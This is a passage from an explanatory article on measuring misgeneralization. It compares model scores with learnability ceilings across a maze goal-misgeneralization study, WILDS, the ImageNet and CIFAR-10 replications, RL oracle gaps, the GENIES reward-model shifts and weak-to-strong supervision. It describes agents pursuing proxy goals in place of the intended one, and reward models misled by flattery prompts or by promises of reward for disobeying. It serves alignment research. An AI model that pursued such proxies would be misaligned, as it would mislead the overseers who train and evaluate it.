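Their score is also the right ceiling, because some test levels are impossible. The program that generates the mazes places walls at random and doesn't check that the mouse can reach the cheese. In the corner game, about 7% of the mazes from the distinguishing generator have no route to the cheese, so even a perfect mouse would get it in only about 93%. Someone who expected 100% would mistake the missing 7% for a failure to learn the goal.

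One could instead calculate the best possible score, using a program that Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote to find the best reward in any given level. That score would be the ceiling for a perfect player, whereas the $\alpha = 1$ score reflects both the impossible levels and whatever this learner can't manage with this much training. A large gap between the two would suggest that the learner has trouble with the task itself.

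The impossible levels also affect the comparison between test sets. About 18% of the mazes with the cheese in the corner are unsolvable, because it takes fewer walls to block off a corner. A mouse that always went for the cheese would therefore score lower on these familiar mazes than on the shifted ones.

### Checking capability and proxy reward

A low score on distinguishing levels could still mean that an agent is unable to find its way, rather than that it is pursuing the wrong goal. To check this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues report two further measurements in an appendix.

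Every agent was first scored on non-distinguishing levels. In both cheese games, all the agents did well whatever the training mixture, so they could all find their way through a maze. In the game with keys and chests, all did well except the agents trained at $\alpha = 1$. Those agents had trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, while the non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so these levels were unfamiliar to them. Training only on distinguishing levels therefore gives a good ceiling for the distinguishing test, but it can introduce a distribution shift on the non-distinguishing one.

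They also scored the agents on the distinguishing levels by the proxy goal. The mouse got a point for first reaching the corner, or for collecting the dish. For keys and chests, where the proxy is harder to define, they recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. There are at most three chests to open, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the mouse is collecting keys for their own sake. Across the training mixtures, proxy scores were higher where true scores were lower. Agents that missed the cheese were reaching the corner or the dish, so they could still navigate the test mazes.

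Neither measurement could replace the $\alpha = 1$ agents, because a mouse that can run to the corner of any maze might still be unable to learn to look for cheese. The $\alpha = 1$ agents show that a mouse can learn this, but not what a different mouse was doing when it failed to get the cheese.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

The study's main purpose was to test a remedy, which also provides further evidence about what the agents could learn. The regret of a policy in a level is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets:

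$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere but reachable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore let a second program, the adversary, choose training levels where the mouse's regret is high. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The researchers prove that if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent's true reward in deployment will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the mixture of levels.

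In practice, the adversary has to find the distinguishing levels first. The simpler method stores high-regret levels and replays them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner game, every regret-based method avoided misgeneralization when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, while standard training failed at that share. All the methods used the same network and the same number of update steps, so standard training's failure can't be due to a network too small to learn the goal or to too few updates.

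ACCEL was robust in all three games at every non-zero share tested when the researchers gave it the exact regret. In the keys and chests game, it did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own past scores. These estimates were poor because high scores are hard to get by luck when chests are scarce.

The impossible mazes are also why the adversary should look for high regret and not just low reward. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, because no policy could have done better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary choose the levels with the lowest reward, usually about 80% of the mazes it stored in the corner game had no route to the cheese. The mouse learned almost nothing from them and did badly even on ordinary levels.

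## Benchmarks of real-world shifts that train on part of the test distribution

With real data, researchers train the model on some examples from the test distribution, meaning the source of the shifted test data, and score it on others. If it does well, it can learn what the shifted test requires. Researchers use this method because nobody can list every cue in a photograph of a wheat field, or write down the rule for recognising a head of wheat. When they know the proxy, they can remove it instead, for example by placing a coin at random or training on greyscale digits.

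In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled a benchmark of ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. In one, a model trained on tissue slides from three hospitals has to find tumours in slides from another hospital. They wanted only datasets in which the shift itself substantially lowers performance, so they needed a way to measure its effect.

### Harder images or a harmful shift

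The usual method is to compare a model's score on the shifted test with its score on held-out data from the training distribution. The two sets differ in how familiar they are to the model, but they can also differ in difficulty. In the wheat dataset, a model trained on photographs from Europe must draw boxes around wheat heads in photographs from North America and Australia. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. A model might do worse on photographs from those regions even if it had trained only on photographs from them.

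Write $A(P \to Q)$ for the score of a learner trained on data from $P$ and tested on new data from $Q$. The usual gap then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{A(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - A(\text{test} \to \text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} \;+\; \underbrace{A(\text{test} \to \text{test}) - A(\text{train} \to \text{test})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}$$

The term $A(\text{test} \to \text{test})$ is the ceiling from a learnability check. Without it, there is no way to tell the two parts apart.

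The wheat model scored 77.1% on new European images and 51.2% on the shifted test, a gap of 26 points. Koh and colleagues then trained a second model, replacing some of the European training images with half of the images from each test location and keeping the training set the same size. On the other half, the second model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%, a gap of 14 points. The greater difficulty of the test images may therefore account for the other 12 points of the original gap. This estimate is rough because the second model still trained mostly on European images and might have scored higher with more images from the test regions.

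### Five comparison settings

Koh and colleagues describe five ways to get a score to compare with the shifted one:

| Setting | What the comparison score is | Controls for test difficulty? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Train and score on the test distribution | Yes | Needs as much labelled test data as there was training data |
| Mixed-to-test | Train on a mixture of both distributions, score on the test distribution | Yes | Can give too low a ceiling, since one model has to fit both |
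| Train-to-train | Train and score on the training distribution | No | The held-out data may be easier or harder than the test |
| Average | Take the model's average over all groups and compare it with its worst group | No | The worst group may simply be harder |
| Random split | Shuffle all the data together, then split it again | No | The new test set is a different mixture from the shifted one |

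Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but none of the ten datasets had enough test data for it. Train-to-train takes little extra work because it reuses the original model. It is reasonable when there are many sources and the test sources are chosen at random, as with the 323 wildlife cameras in another of the datasets, but much riskier when the test set comes from one unusual hospital.

Koh and colleagues call mixed-to-test a "sanity check" because it shows whether a single model can fit both distributions, as a robust model must. A test-to-test score can't show this, since a model might be able to fit either distribution alone but not both together.

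The satellite-image dataset passes this check, since one network could evidently handle both periods. The task is to classify buildings and land use, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. When later images made up half of the training set, average accuracy on the later test rose from 53.0% to 57.4%, while accuracy on the earlier period fell only from 59.7% to 59.0%.

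Koh and colleagues left a genomics dataset out of the benchmark because models trained on several cell types did poorly even on those types. The task was to predict where a protein called JUND binds to DNA. Models trained and tested on a single cell type had an average precision of 62.4, while models trained on several types together scored 54.1 on those same types and 42.9 on an unseen type. Koh and colleagues concluded that either the network was too limited or the inputs lacked the necessary information, so a better training method would probably not help much. Training was also unstable, which makes the comparison less certain.

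### The results and their controls

These are seven of the ten results. The scores are accuracies, except for the animals, which are scored by macro F1 (which gives rare and common species equal weight), and the molecules, which are scored by average precision.

| Task | Shift | Comparison setting | Comparison score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | New regions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 |
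| Genetic treatments, from images of cells | New laboratory batches | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Land use, worst region | Later years | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Tumours | New hospital | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animals | New cameras | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Activity of molecules | New chemical structures | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Toxic comments | Worst demographic group | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 |

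Only the first three rows and a dataset on poverty control for test difficulty; the last four rows and the results for product reviews and code completion don't. This makes the largest gap in the table, 36 points for toxic comments, one of the hardest to interpret. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree more about whether comments mentioning certain groups are toxic. They couldn't train a separate model for each group, because some groups are too small.

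In a further check on tumours, one of the test hospital's ten slides was moved into the training set and the models were scored on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, averaged over ten runs, a gap of about 12 points compared with the headline 23. The slide added less than 2% to the training data, so this network could probably score above 82.9% with more slides from that hospital. The gain is still good evidence that much of the original drop came from the shift. It is unclear how much of the remaining 10 points comes from harder slides.

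Comparing the score on shifted data with the score on new data from the training distribution can also make a shift look too small. In the cell-image dataset, the model scored 35.9% on new images from familiar batches and 29.9% on the shifted test, a gap of 6 points. Training on images from the test batches raised the score on the shifted test to 39.8%, so the gap was about 10 points. The shifted test happened to contain slightly more of the cell type that the model found easiest.

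In one dataset that Koh and colleagues rejected, training on the worst-scoring group didn't help. The dataset contains records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, 36.2% of the white pedestrians the model flagged had one, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. A model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better for them, at 13.1%, so a shortage of training examples from that group didn't cause the disparity. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

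### New versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Test difficulty can change even when researchers try to keep everything the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for two standard image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), by repeating the original collection and labelling procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

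They split the difference in error between the original test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L$ is the error rate, and $D$ and $D'$ are the distributions behind the two test sets. The first part reflects years of tuning models to the same test images, the second reflects any difference between the distributions, and the third reflects random sampling of the new test set. Sampling error is too small to explain the drops, since the 95% margin on 10,000 images is at most about 1 point. Tuning is also an unlikely explanation. If it accounted for later models' high scores, their advantage should have shrunk on the new images, but each extra point on the original test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10.

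That leaves the distributions. To see how much image selection matters, Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. They varied how often crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its class:

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked the image | Change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
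| At least 70% of workers picked it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

Clearer examples are evidently much easier, and the choice of images alone can change accuracy by 14 points. But this doesn't fully explain the original drop. Workers picked the original images 71% of the time, so by this measure the matched set should have been about equally hard.

Recht and colleagues also show how a change in difficulty could produce the pattern across models. Give each model a skill $s$, and let the difficulty of the images follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If a model is right about an image of difficulty $\tau$ with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then its accuracy is

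$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

Suppose the fraction is 1 for one model and 0.5 for another, so they score 84% and 69%. If harder images lower both fractions by 0.5, the scores become 69% and 50%. Both models lose a lot of accuracy, the better one loses less, and their order stays the same, as mostly happened with the real models. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

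The new CIFAR-10 images don't seem harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for models in each set, and scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones on average. The study was small, with only 115 new images.

Recht and colleagues ran a kind of mixed-to-test check on CIFAR-10. They added about 1,000 of the new images to the 50,000 in the training set and tested a network on the rest. Its accuracy was 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. They suggest that either there was no large shift or the network couldn't learn the new distribution. Another possibility is that 1,000 images were too few, although a similar proportion of new data was enough to make a large difference for tumours. They also trained networks to tell the original images from the new ones, and these were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely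 better than guessing. This makes a large, simple shift less likely, but such a test could easily miss small differences in difficulty.

### Training language models on the test questions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, turned the comparison between a model and its ceiling into a score for benchmarks. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. One copy trained on a benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", on its test questions. They then scored both on the test questions and calculated the Oracle Performance Gap:

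$$\text{OPG} = \frac{\text{oracle's score} - \text{ordinary model's score}}{\text{oracle's score}}$$

For example, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 87.04% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after ordinary training. The oracle scored 87.98%, so the gap was 1.07% as a share of the oracle's score. That was the largest gap in the main reinforcement learning experiments, which covered two model sizes and four benchmarks. The lowest was −0.77%, where the oracle did slightly worse. The gaps also stayed small with another training algorithm, with Llama-3-8B and on non-mathematical questions.

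With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, the gaps ranged from 4.66% to 36.04%. Chen and colleagues treat these as normal gaps between seen and unseen questions, but they are measured from oracle scores that are poor estimates of the best the learner could do. In five of the eight cases, the oracle scored lower than the original model had before this training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smaller model fell from 62.2% to 40.0% after training on the test questions themselves.

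Chen and colleagues interpret a near-zero gap as a weakness in the benchmark. They argue that if seeing the test questions gives no advantage, those questions must be very similar to the training questions, so a high score doesn't show whether the model is really generalizing or just matching patterns. They conclude that keeping test questions unseen is no longer enough to measure progress in reinforcement learning.

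A less worrying interpretation of a small gap is that the ordinary model is already near the ceiling for this learner, as one would hope when both sets of questions come from the same source. A small gap can also mean that the training had little effect whichever questions it used. On MATH, for example, the smaller model gained only 2.4 points from either set. But on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, the larger model rose from 52.2% to about 75% with both sets, so the small gap there does show that what it learned carried over to new questions.

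Unlike the WILDS comparison models, the oracle is also tested on the same questions it trained on. Memorising them could raise its score without any better grasp of the subject. The small gaps suggest that memorisation had little effect overall, but it may have raised scores on hard problems. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained separate models on mathematics problems of five difficulty levels. On the hardest training problems, the larger model scored 64.0% when trained on them and 52.0% when trained on the easiest. On new problems of the same difficulty, a similar comparison gave 52.5% and 50.0%.

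Chen and colleagues have separate evidence that a model with narrow skills can score highly. They rewrote MATH problems to include a false rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, and told the models to use it. The larger model scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems, and in the examples they examined, it had applied the usual rule. But it had never trained on problems like these, so the low score doesn't show whether it could have learned to follow the new rules. Training a model on some of the rewritten problems and testing it on others would measure how well it can learn to do so.

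### Proxies in the test distribution

A model trained on part of the test distribution may learn proxies that work in that distribution. Its accuracy, used as a ceiling, is then higher than a model that uses only the intended rule could reach.

The wildlife cameras are probably the clearest case. Each camera has a fixed background and its own regular animals, so a network can learn to associate a particular clearing with a particular species. This works on new pictures from the same cameras, which were used for the comparison score of 47.0, but not on pictures from a new camera. Koh and colleagues suspect that this kind of overfitting explains the drop to 31.0. If so, part of the 47.0 came from recognising backgrounds and is not evidence that the network could recognise the animals.

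The cell images have a similar problem. The laboratory photographed two places in each well, a small container of treated cells. For the mixed-to-test comparison, one photograph of each test well was in the training set and the other was in the test set. The network had therefore been trained on the same well with the correct label, and could have used quirks of that well or batch in addition to the effect of the treatment.

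In the wheat comparison, images from the same place, date and camera appear on both sides of the split. The benefit varied widely, with accuracy rising from 17.9% to 48.9% in one session at Maricopa in the United States but only from 77.1% to 78.3% at Saskatoon in Canada. The Maricopa photographs have strong contrast and many heads hidden under leaves. The network may have learned to find wheat in such conditions, or it may have learned what the plants in that session looked like.

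A better split would put each session or well entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The tumour check does this with slides, so the network couldn't do well by recognising slides from training. It could still have relied on features specific to the hospital, such as how its staff stain tissue. Testing on another hospital would help reveal that, although a low score there could again come from harder slides.

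Fitting both distributions doesn't show that a model has learned the intended rule either. A large network can learn one proxy for European fields and another for American ones, and use the look of the photograph to choose between them. This would count as a success under mixed-to-test. To rule it out, researchers need target data without the proxies, which is easier to get when they can control how the examples and labels are made.

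## Reward models scored against a model trained on correct labels

Researchers have that control when they study reward models, because they can write the examples and decide the correct answers themselves. A reward model is a language model that scores responses. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, then use its scores as the reward when training a chatbot by reinforcement learning. During that training, it has to judge many responses that nobody has labelled, including some that people can't judge reliably. If it has learned a proxy such as "longer is better", the chatbot will learn to write long responses.

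To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model's probability that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$ is then

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and training pushes this towards 1 when the label favours $y_1$. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the better response gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

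### Dividing by what the model can learn

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another. The intended rule was to prefer the response that follows the instruction. Some of their 69 distribution shifts change only the subject, for example from Python programming to US history. In others, the rule conflicts with a proxy. In one of these, the better response is always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test. In another, the prompt promises the responder $100 for disobeying.

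A reward model might do badly on Spanish instructions just because it had little Spanish in its pretraining. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues also train the same language model on examples of the test task and measure its accuracy on other examples of that task. They try seven methods and keep the best score, which they call target-tuned capability, $T$. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, was the best method for 81% of the test datasets.

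This is a learnability check, and $T$ is its ceiling. Let $S$ be the test accuracy of the model trained on the original data. Let $Z$ be the accuracy without any reward training, when one simply picks the response that the pretrained model rates as more probable. Then

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

Subtracting $Z$ avoids giving the training credit for what the pretrained model already did. For example, a model trained on programming scored 58.8% on questions that invite common misconceptions, where $T$ was 93.9% and $Z$ was 40.7%. Its elicitation was 58.8/93.9, or 0.63, and its differential elicitation was 18.1/93.9, or 0.19. These are some of the results for LLaMA-30B:

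| Training data | Test | $S$ | $Z$ | $T$ | $S/T$ | $(S-Z)/T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Programming | Instructions to answer wrongly | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Pattern puzzles | Prompts that invite flattery | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.13 | −0.24 |
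| Mathematics | Promises of a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 0.50 | −0.03 |

The ceiling is above 90% in every row, so the low scores don't come from an inability to learn the test task. The same holds for most of the 69 shifts. LLaMA-30B averaged 66% across them, although $T$ was usually close to 100%. $S$ correlated with $Z$ ($r = 0.7$) but hardly at all with $T$ ($r < 0.07$). The reward models tended to fail when the pretrained model gave the correct response a low probability.

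Clymer and colleagues describe elicitation as the share of examples a model gets right out of those it is capable of getting right, but a coin toss would score at least 0.5 on this ratio. The 0.50 in the last row is therefore what one would expect from guessing, and doesn't mean that the model used half of its ability.

Differential elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. The programming model scores 0.25 on the instructions to answer wrongly, higher than on the misconceptions, but it was right less often than random guessing, which would have scored 0.33. On the shift from short to long responses, mass mean shift, which classifies responses by a direction in the model's internal activity, scored 0.63, only 0.11 above the 0.52 for random guessing. Since $T$ can't exceed 1, that difference means the method was right on at most about 61% of the pairs.

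Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark, also called GENIES. The mass mean shift method did best, with an average differential elicitation of 0.12, while a model that matched its ceiling on every shift would have averaged 0.48. LoRA averaged only 0.04, although it reached 94% when trained on the test tasks themselves. Evidently, a method can be good at learning a task from direct examples without being good at carrying the intended rule over from other data.

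### When the check teaches the skill

Clymer and colleagues want $T$ to measure what the pretrained model can already do, with fine-tuning only bringing out those abilities, but fine-tuning can also teach new ones. One of their datasets contains puzzles that give clues about seven materials, such as "A is the most dense" and "F is less dense than D", and ask for the second densest. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B scored 99% on the hard version. The method for solving these puzzles is quite simple, so the researchers suspect that the score is this high because the network built a circuit for them during fine-tuning.

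This wouldn't matter for the red squares and blue circles, where the question is whether a network can learn shape from pictures, and learning it during the check is enough to show that it can. In GENIES, the models tested on ranking puzzles train on general instructions and questions, so any skill at these puzzles has to come from pretraining. If it didn't, the models had no chance of reaching the 99% ceiling, and their low scores would look like evidence that they had learned the wrong rule when they actually lacked the skill.

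To limit the problem, Clymer and colleagues fine-tune on no more than 650 examples of the test task. Their LoRA runs use 100 steps of 32 examples each, which is about five passes over the 650. The 650-example limit probably stops a model from learning a language or a large body of facts. But judging by the 99%, a model can still learn a short procedure, so no single limit can suit both kinds of task.

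The speed of learning is better evidence. In another experiment, Clymer and colleagues replaced a few of the 650 original training examples with examples of the test task. For most of the shifts tested, replacing six was enough to change the model's behaviour completely. As with inoculation, this suggests that the model already had the skill and that the original data did not determine which rule it should learn.

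Slow learning is harder to interpret. After training on pairs where the shorter response was usually better, the model kept choosing shorter responses even when 10% of its training pairs favoured the longer one. Its training error still fell to almost zero, so it may have memorised the exceptions.

One could also train a randomly initialized copy of the network on the same 650 puzzles. If it also reached 99%, the puzzles alone would be enough to teach the skill, and $T$ would be no evidence about pretraining. The paper doesn't report this control.

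### When the ceiling's own data contain a proxy

The flattery tests have a different problem. In these datasets, particular prompts always go with the correct answers, so a model trained on them can score highly by recognising the prompt. This may also be why six examples sometimes had such a large effect. Clymer and colleagues therefore made "reference" versions without the flattery prompts and measured $T$ on those.

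This removes the known proxy. But as with the birds on grey backgrounds, $T$ may be too high for a test that includes the proxy. Keeping the prompts while varying which answer is correct would give a fairer ceiling.

Most shifts have no separate reference version, and some of the test sets have simple patterns. In one, the instructions always ask for a wrong answer, so a model can do well by preferring wrong answers and ignoring the instructions. The ceiling of 95.2% on that test therefore shows that the model can learn to pick wrong answers, but not that it can learn to pick them only when asked.

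Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that $T$ doesn't show whether a model has a general concept of following instructions. They suggest fine-tuning on one varied set of instructions instead of a separate narrow set for each test. If that set mixed requests for right and wrong answers, much like the mixed-to-test comparison in WILDS, the model would have to use the instruction.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

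The reward models in GENIES at least trained on correct labels. When a task is too hard for people to judge, some of the training labels will be wrong as well. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI, with a small model standing in for the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its test accuracy is $w$.
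2. Use it to label new examples, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the student, and its accuracy is $s$.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy, $c$, is the ceiling.

Weak-to-strong generalization happens when the student does better than its supervisor. The proxy here is "answer as the weak model would". As in Colored MNIST, the proxy fits the training labels better than the intended rule does, because it matches all of them, while the intended rule disagrees with every label the weak model got wrong. A student with unlimited data would therefore learn to copy its supervisor. If the ceiling $c$ is well above $w$, the large model could have done better, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why the student stays close to $w$.

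Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap between $w$ and $c$. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually closed about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

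The students showed clear signs of copying the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. But larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at predicting human mistakes than these students were at predicting a small model's, which would make copying a bigger problem.

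They also tried to discourage copying by mixing the student's own answers into its training labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write this training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy (a measure of how far a prediction is from its label), $f(x)$ is the student's prediction, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The extra term contains no information about the correct answers, so the student must have had much of what it needed already.

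### What the strong ceiling measures

The ceiling is the score from one way of training the large model on correct labels, and a different way can raise it. In the reward-modelling experiment, Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the large model to predict the text of the conversations, without using the preference labels. This improved the students, but it also improved the models trained on correct labels. The earlier ceiling had therefore not captured "everything the strong model knows", which is what Burns and colleagues say it should intuitively correspond to.

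They then compared the new students with the new ceiling, and the share recovered still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Using the old ceiling would have overstated the improvement.

The ceiling can also include things the model learned from the correct labels. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the frozen pretrained model's internal activity averaged 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The extra 10 points may be new learning, or knowledge that a linear classifier can't extract. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before fitting the linear classifier raised the classifier's average to 78%. Even partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activity, much as networks trained on confounded bird pictures had useful features for recognising birds.

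A student may also gain knowledge from weak labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy. It attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model is right about some things that the other gets wrong. On this account, a student that beats its teacher has combined knowledge from its own pretraining with knowledge from the teacher's labels.

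Burns and colleagues also caution that the pretraining text probably includes people's answers to similar questions, which may make this knowledge unusually easy to elicit. Skills that no human has demonstrated might be harder to elicit. As a partial test, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise models built on DINO, an image network pretrained without class labels. These models still did much better than AlexNet.

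### Performance gap recovered

To compare students across tasks, Burns and colleagues express each student's gain as a share of the gain that was available. The difference between the ceiling and the supervisor splits into what the student gained and what it missed:

$$c - w = (s - w) + (c - s)$$

Dividing by $c - w$ and rearranging gives the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w} = 1 - \frac{c - s}{c - w}$$

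A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1, or 100%.

Each extra point of accuracy adds $1/(c-w)$ to this score. That is 4 percentage points of PGR when the ceiling is 25 points above the supervisor, and 1,250 when the ceiling is only 0.08 points above.

A gap that small does occur. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 2 billion. Three of their results appear below, with one from Lang and colleagues for contrast:

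| Student and data | Supervisor $w$ | Ceiling $c$ | Student $s$ | Change in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97% | 88.05% | 89.20% | +1.23 | 1,537.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Anthropic Helpful | 71.05% | 71.31% | 67.63% | −3.42 | −1,315.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer3 | 74.03% | 79.34% | 58.36% | −15.67 | −295.1% |
| Qwen-14B, BoolQ | 64.91% | 89.91% | 61.02% | −3.89 | −15.56% |

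The 1,537.5% comes from an improvement of 1.23 points. The student with −1,315.4% lost 3.42 points, and the student with −295.1% lost more than four times that. The BoolQ student lost slightly more than 3.42 points, but the gap on BoolQ is wide, so its loss comes to only −15.56%.

The top two rows effectively fail the learnability check. Training the larger model on correct labels gave it almost no advantage over the small one, so there was nothing to recover. The 0.08-point gap is far smaller than the variation between training runs, so even its sign is uncertain. If $c$ fell below $w$, the ratio would change sign, and a student worse than its supervisor would get a positive score. A pass criterion for $c - w$ would exclude such cases.

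Le and colleagues note this weakness and also report the raw differences in accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) defines PGR but uses test accuracy instead because it shows more detail.

The PKU-SafeRLHF ceiling also understates how well the larger model can do on that test. When Le and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on correct labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, it scored 88.05%. When they trained it on correct labels from two other harmlessness datasets, it scored 93.21% and 95.34% on the PKU-SafeRLHF test.

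### Bad transfer or bad labels

A student can do poorly on an unfamiliar dataset because what it learned doesn't transfer or because its training labels were wrong. Le and colleagues separated these causes by adding another comparison model. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a student on each dataset's weak labels and tested it on the other two datasets of the same type. Doing this with both Llama and Qwen models gave 24 transfers.

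Write $P$ for the training dataset and $Q$ for the new one. As in the WILDS comparisons, $A(P \to Q)$ is the accuracy on $Q$ of the large model trained on $P$, here with correct labels. $A_{\text{weak}}(P \to Q)$ is its accuracy when it trained on weak labels. The student's shortfall is then

$$A(Q \to Q) - A_{\text{weak}}(P \to Q) = \underbrace{A(Q \to Q) - A(P \to Q)}_{\text{transfer}} + \underbrace{A(P \to Q) - A_{\text{weak}}(P \to Q)}_{\text{weak supervision}}$$

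For example, a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with weak labels scored 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful. The same model scored 60.98% when trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels and 72.64% when trained on correct Anthropic Helpful labels. The student fell 18.22 points short of that last score. Transfer accounted for 11.66 points of the gap and weak supervision for 6.56.

The averages over all 24 transfers, in points, are:

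| Training method | Total shortfall | Transfer | Weak supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on weak labels | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| With the student's own answers mixed in | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons based on a set of principles, and the weak model then chooses the label. ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' own method, penalises the student when its internal activity drifts from the pretrained model's. The transfer part is the same in every row because it doesn't involve the student.

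On average, even perfect labels on the original dataset would remove only a small part of the shortfall, but the results vary a lot between transfers. In the full table of accuracies, the transfer part is negative for all four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF, averaging −5.8 points, because of that dataset's low ceilings. It averages 7.4 points for the other 20. The weak-supervision part for ordinary training ranges from −1.85 to 6.56 points, and the student did better than the model trained on correct labels in 9 of the 24 transfers.

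Calling the larger part "transfer" may also imply too much about the model. The datasets differ in their prompts and in who judged the responses. HelpSteer3 uses graded preferences from several people, for example, while UltraFeedback uses GPT-4's ratings. If the judges disagree about what counts as helpful, a model that perfectly learned one dataset's standard would still lose points on the other. Training one model on both datasets with correct labels would show how well a single model can meet both standards, but Le and colleagues don't report this.

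### A supervisor on unfamiliar ground

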